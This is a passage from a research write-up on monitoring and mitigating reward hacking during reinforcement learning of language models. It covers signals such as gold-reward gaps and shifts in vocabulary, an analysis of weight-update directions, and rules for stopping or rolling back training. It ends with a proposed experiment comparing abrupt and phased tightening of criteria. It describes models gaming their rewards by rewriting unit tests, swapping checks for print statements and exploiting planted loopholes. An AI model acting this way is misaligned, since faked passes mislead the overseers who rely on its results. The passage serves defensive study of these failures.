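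### Telling a dip from a burst or an exploit

The pass rate among the re-scored rollouts is a forecast for the first batch after the change. In the example, about 18.4% of rollouts should pass at a mark of 8. In a batch of 256 rollouts, the observed rate should usually be within about five percentage points of this, or somewhat further away if rollouts for the same prompt tend to pass or fail together. A much larger difference suggests a scoring mistake or an unusual set of prompts.

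After the first batch, checking several signals together can help distinguish a temporary drop in reward from a burst of odd behaviour or a lasting exploit.

| Signal | Dip from stricter scoring | Passing burst | Lasting exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Drops as forecast, then recovers | May barely change | Recovers or rises |
| Held-out gold reward | Steady or rising | May fall briefly | Stalls or falls while training reward rises |
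| Response diversity | Little immediate change | Rises or swings, then settles | Often falls as one pattern spreads |
| Pass rate by task type | Falls where re-scoring predicted | Irregular | Rises suspiciously on the hardest tasks |
| Direction of updates | Probably changes little | Not known | May turn away from its earlier course |

The gold reward matters most, but it can mislead by itself. EleutherAI subtracted a secure checker's score from the training score and found that many of the gaps came from honest programs with bugs that the weaker training checker had missed, not from exploits. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore dates the start of hacking to the first update with both a large gap between the training and gold rewards and a large share of high-scoring responses that use the shortcut. The researchers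 smooth both signals and try 12 pairs of thresholds so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary cut-off.

Developers can count how often a model uses a shortcut only once they know what the shortcut is, but changes in vocabulary can point to one they haven't found. When Prime Intellect rewarded stories about an ancient forest for containing "Tuesday", nine other tracked words became more or less common by over five percentage points, because the model was writing a different kind of story. Rewarding "copper" had almost no side effects, since the word fits easily into a forest story. An exploit that blends in with normal responses could likewise leave vocabulary and diversity almost unchanged.

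The variance of a hidden reward within each batch is of limited use as an early warning. Prime Intellect found that it peaked within two updates of the point at which half of the responses contained the word. Any yes-or-no measure varies most when half of the results are yes, so the variance gives no more warning than counting the responses that contain the word.

Developers can break down pass rates by task type to look for the pattern seen in the difficulty experiments. A real improvement should usually appear first on tasks the policy can nearly solve. If passes suddenly rise on problems it has hardly ever solved, developers should read those passes first. A pass on one of the impossible prompts is even stronger evidence of an exploit, and developers can keep testing the policy on these prompts throughout training.

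Developers also need to monitor training for long enough, because an exploit can fade and then return. Wu and Tang saw this in both of their models, in all five seeds. During the first ten updates, many responses rewrote the tests, but the new tests still contained checks that the model's own solutions failed. The attempts then became less common for about 15 updates before returning in a form that worked, with print statements in place of the checks. Someone who watched only the first 25 updates might have thought the early attempts were temporary.

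Planted exploits took over after about 25 to 100 updates in the experiments where they spread quickly, and later in others. These figures depend on the learning rate, the batch size and the exploit, so they don't set a standard monitoring period. They do suggest that ten updates without signs of an exploit after a change are weak evidence of safety.

### The direction of policy updates

Developers may also be able to detect hacking from changes in the model's parameters, without reading its responses. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, start with the total change in each of the model's weight matrices since training began,

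ΔW(t) = W(t) − W(0).

Singular value decomposition splits this change into simple components and ranks them by size. The largest component has a direction u(t), which describes the change's main effect on the layer's output. If u(20) and u(80) have unit length, the absolute value of their dot product measures how closely the directions at updates 20 and 80 match, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (aligned).

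In one experiment, a model with three billion parameters was trained on maths problems, with and without a loophole. Without the loophole, the average similarity was about 0.8 in nearly every type of weight matrix. In the run where the model hacked the reward, the average was about 0.2 lower, and similarity in the worst layers sometimes fell below 0.1.

It is not yet clear that this would give an early warning. Ordinary RL training reached a reward of about 0.9 through the loophole within about 50 updates, so the model was already relying on the exploit by update 80. The researchers also describe the study as preliminary.

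After the criterion is tightened, a change in the direction the weights move isn't enough to show hacking, because a policy that adapts without exploiting a loophole may also need to move in a new direction. A second run with the same change of criterion but with the loophole closed would be a better comparison. Measuring the change in weights from the checkpoint saved just before the tightening, instead of from the start of training, should also make a new direction easier to see.

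Deng, Huang and colleagues also used update directions to limit reward hacking. They trained briefly on clean examples, recorded the main directions of change, and kept only the part of each later RL update that followed those directions. After two passes through the data, the true reward was zero with ordinary training and between 0.51 and 0.53 with their method. After a reward criterion is tightened, the same constraint could hinder learning if the new criterion requires skills that the clean examples didn't teach.

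### Continuing or going back

Developers should decide before the change which results would make them stop, so that they don't ignore other signs because the training reward is rising. If the training reward drops as forecast and the gold reward holds steady, they can continue. If odd responses appear but the gold reward holds steady and no exploit is spreading, they can keep watching. If the gold reward falls and an exploit appears more often, they should stop.

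If a GRPO policy passes the stricter criterion too rarely to learn, it has changed little, so developers can keep the current policy and return to an easier criterion, as animal trainers do after repeated failures. If an exploit has spread, relaxing the criterion won't remove it, so it is safer to restore the saved checkpoint, close the loophole and try again. Restoring a checkpoint is a milder version of restarting from the supervised model, which worked best when researchers replaced reward models.

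The checkpoint should include the optimiser's state, so that the restored run doesn't carry over momentum from the failed one. Developers should also keep some earlier checkpoints, because the exploit may already have been spreading when they made the change.

### A controlled comparison

A team could test directly whether abrupt changes cause more hacking than gradual ones. It would need to compare an abrupt and a gradual schedule that end with the same criterion, running each with and without a loophole. The run_tests() environment would suit this well. The criterion could be the share of unit tests a program must pass, rising from 50% to 100%, and the loophole would be replacing the test function, which would earn full reward at every level.

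Each run would last 240 updates. In the abrupt version, the requirement would jump from 50% to 100% at update 90. In the phased version, it would rise by five percentage points every 10 updates, from update 45 to update 135. The average time of these rises is update 90, so both schedules would have the same average strictness over the run. They would also have the same final criterion and number of updates. This avoids a problem in the length experiments, where one schedule was often looser for longer or had more training.

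The loophole would stay closed in every run until update 45 and then open in half of them. For each seed, the team could therefore train one policy to that point, then continue from that checkpoint under all four conditions. Hacking took 80 to 100 updates to become dominant in the original environment, so the exploit should still be fairly uncommon at the jump. If it spread too soon in a pilot, the team could make the loophole harder to use. They should also run some policies with the loophole open and the requirement fixed at 50%, to measure how much hacking occurs without tightening.

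The main result would be the number of runs in which hacks outnumber honest solutions by the end. The team should also record

- the first update at which half of the rollouts are hacks,
- accuracy on new problems with the loophole closed, and
- hacking and response diversity during the 20 updates after the jump, compared with the same updates in the phased runs.

The last of these would test for a temporary burst of hacking, which final scores can't reveal. The runs without a loophole would show whether the schedule affects learning for reasons other than hacking. For instance, if the abrupt change reduced accuracy by the same amount with and without the loophole, hacking would not explain the loss. If phased runs hacked as often as abrupt ones but later, the smaller steps would have left more time to find the exploit but not prevented the hacking.

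The number of seeds is critical because runs tend to end with either substantial hacking or almost none. In *Steering RL Training*, most runs that used a penalty or left out detected hacks ended with either almost no hacking or hacking at 40% to 60%. Suppose seven of ten abrupt runs and four of ten phased runs ended in hacking. A gap at least that large would occur more than a third of the time even if the schedule made no difference. With ten runs per schedule, a convincing result would need a gap of about nine runs against three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between hacking rates of 70% and 40%, the team would need about 42 runs per schedule.

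The timing of hacking also varies considerably. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva compared pairs of sets of five runs, where the runs differed only in their seeds. The median time at which hacking became dominant differed by 24% on average between the two sets. Five seeds per schedule would therefore be too few to detect a modest delay in hacking.

The main experiment would take 104 runs: 42 seeds for each schedule with the loophole open and ten for each with it closed. If each run used as many GPU-hours as the average run of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the smallest in *SimHack*, the experiment would take about 1,400 hours on an A100 GPU, less than a sixth of what the researchers used for their full set of runs. A much less expensive pilot could raise the number of checks a text must pass from one to nine, either abruptly or in steps. Prime Intellect reports spending $0.64 on a 30-minute run,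 so 104 such runs would cost about $67.
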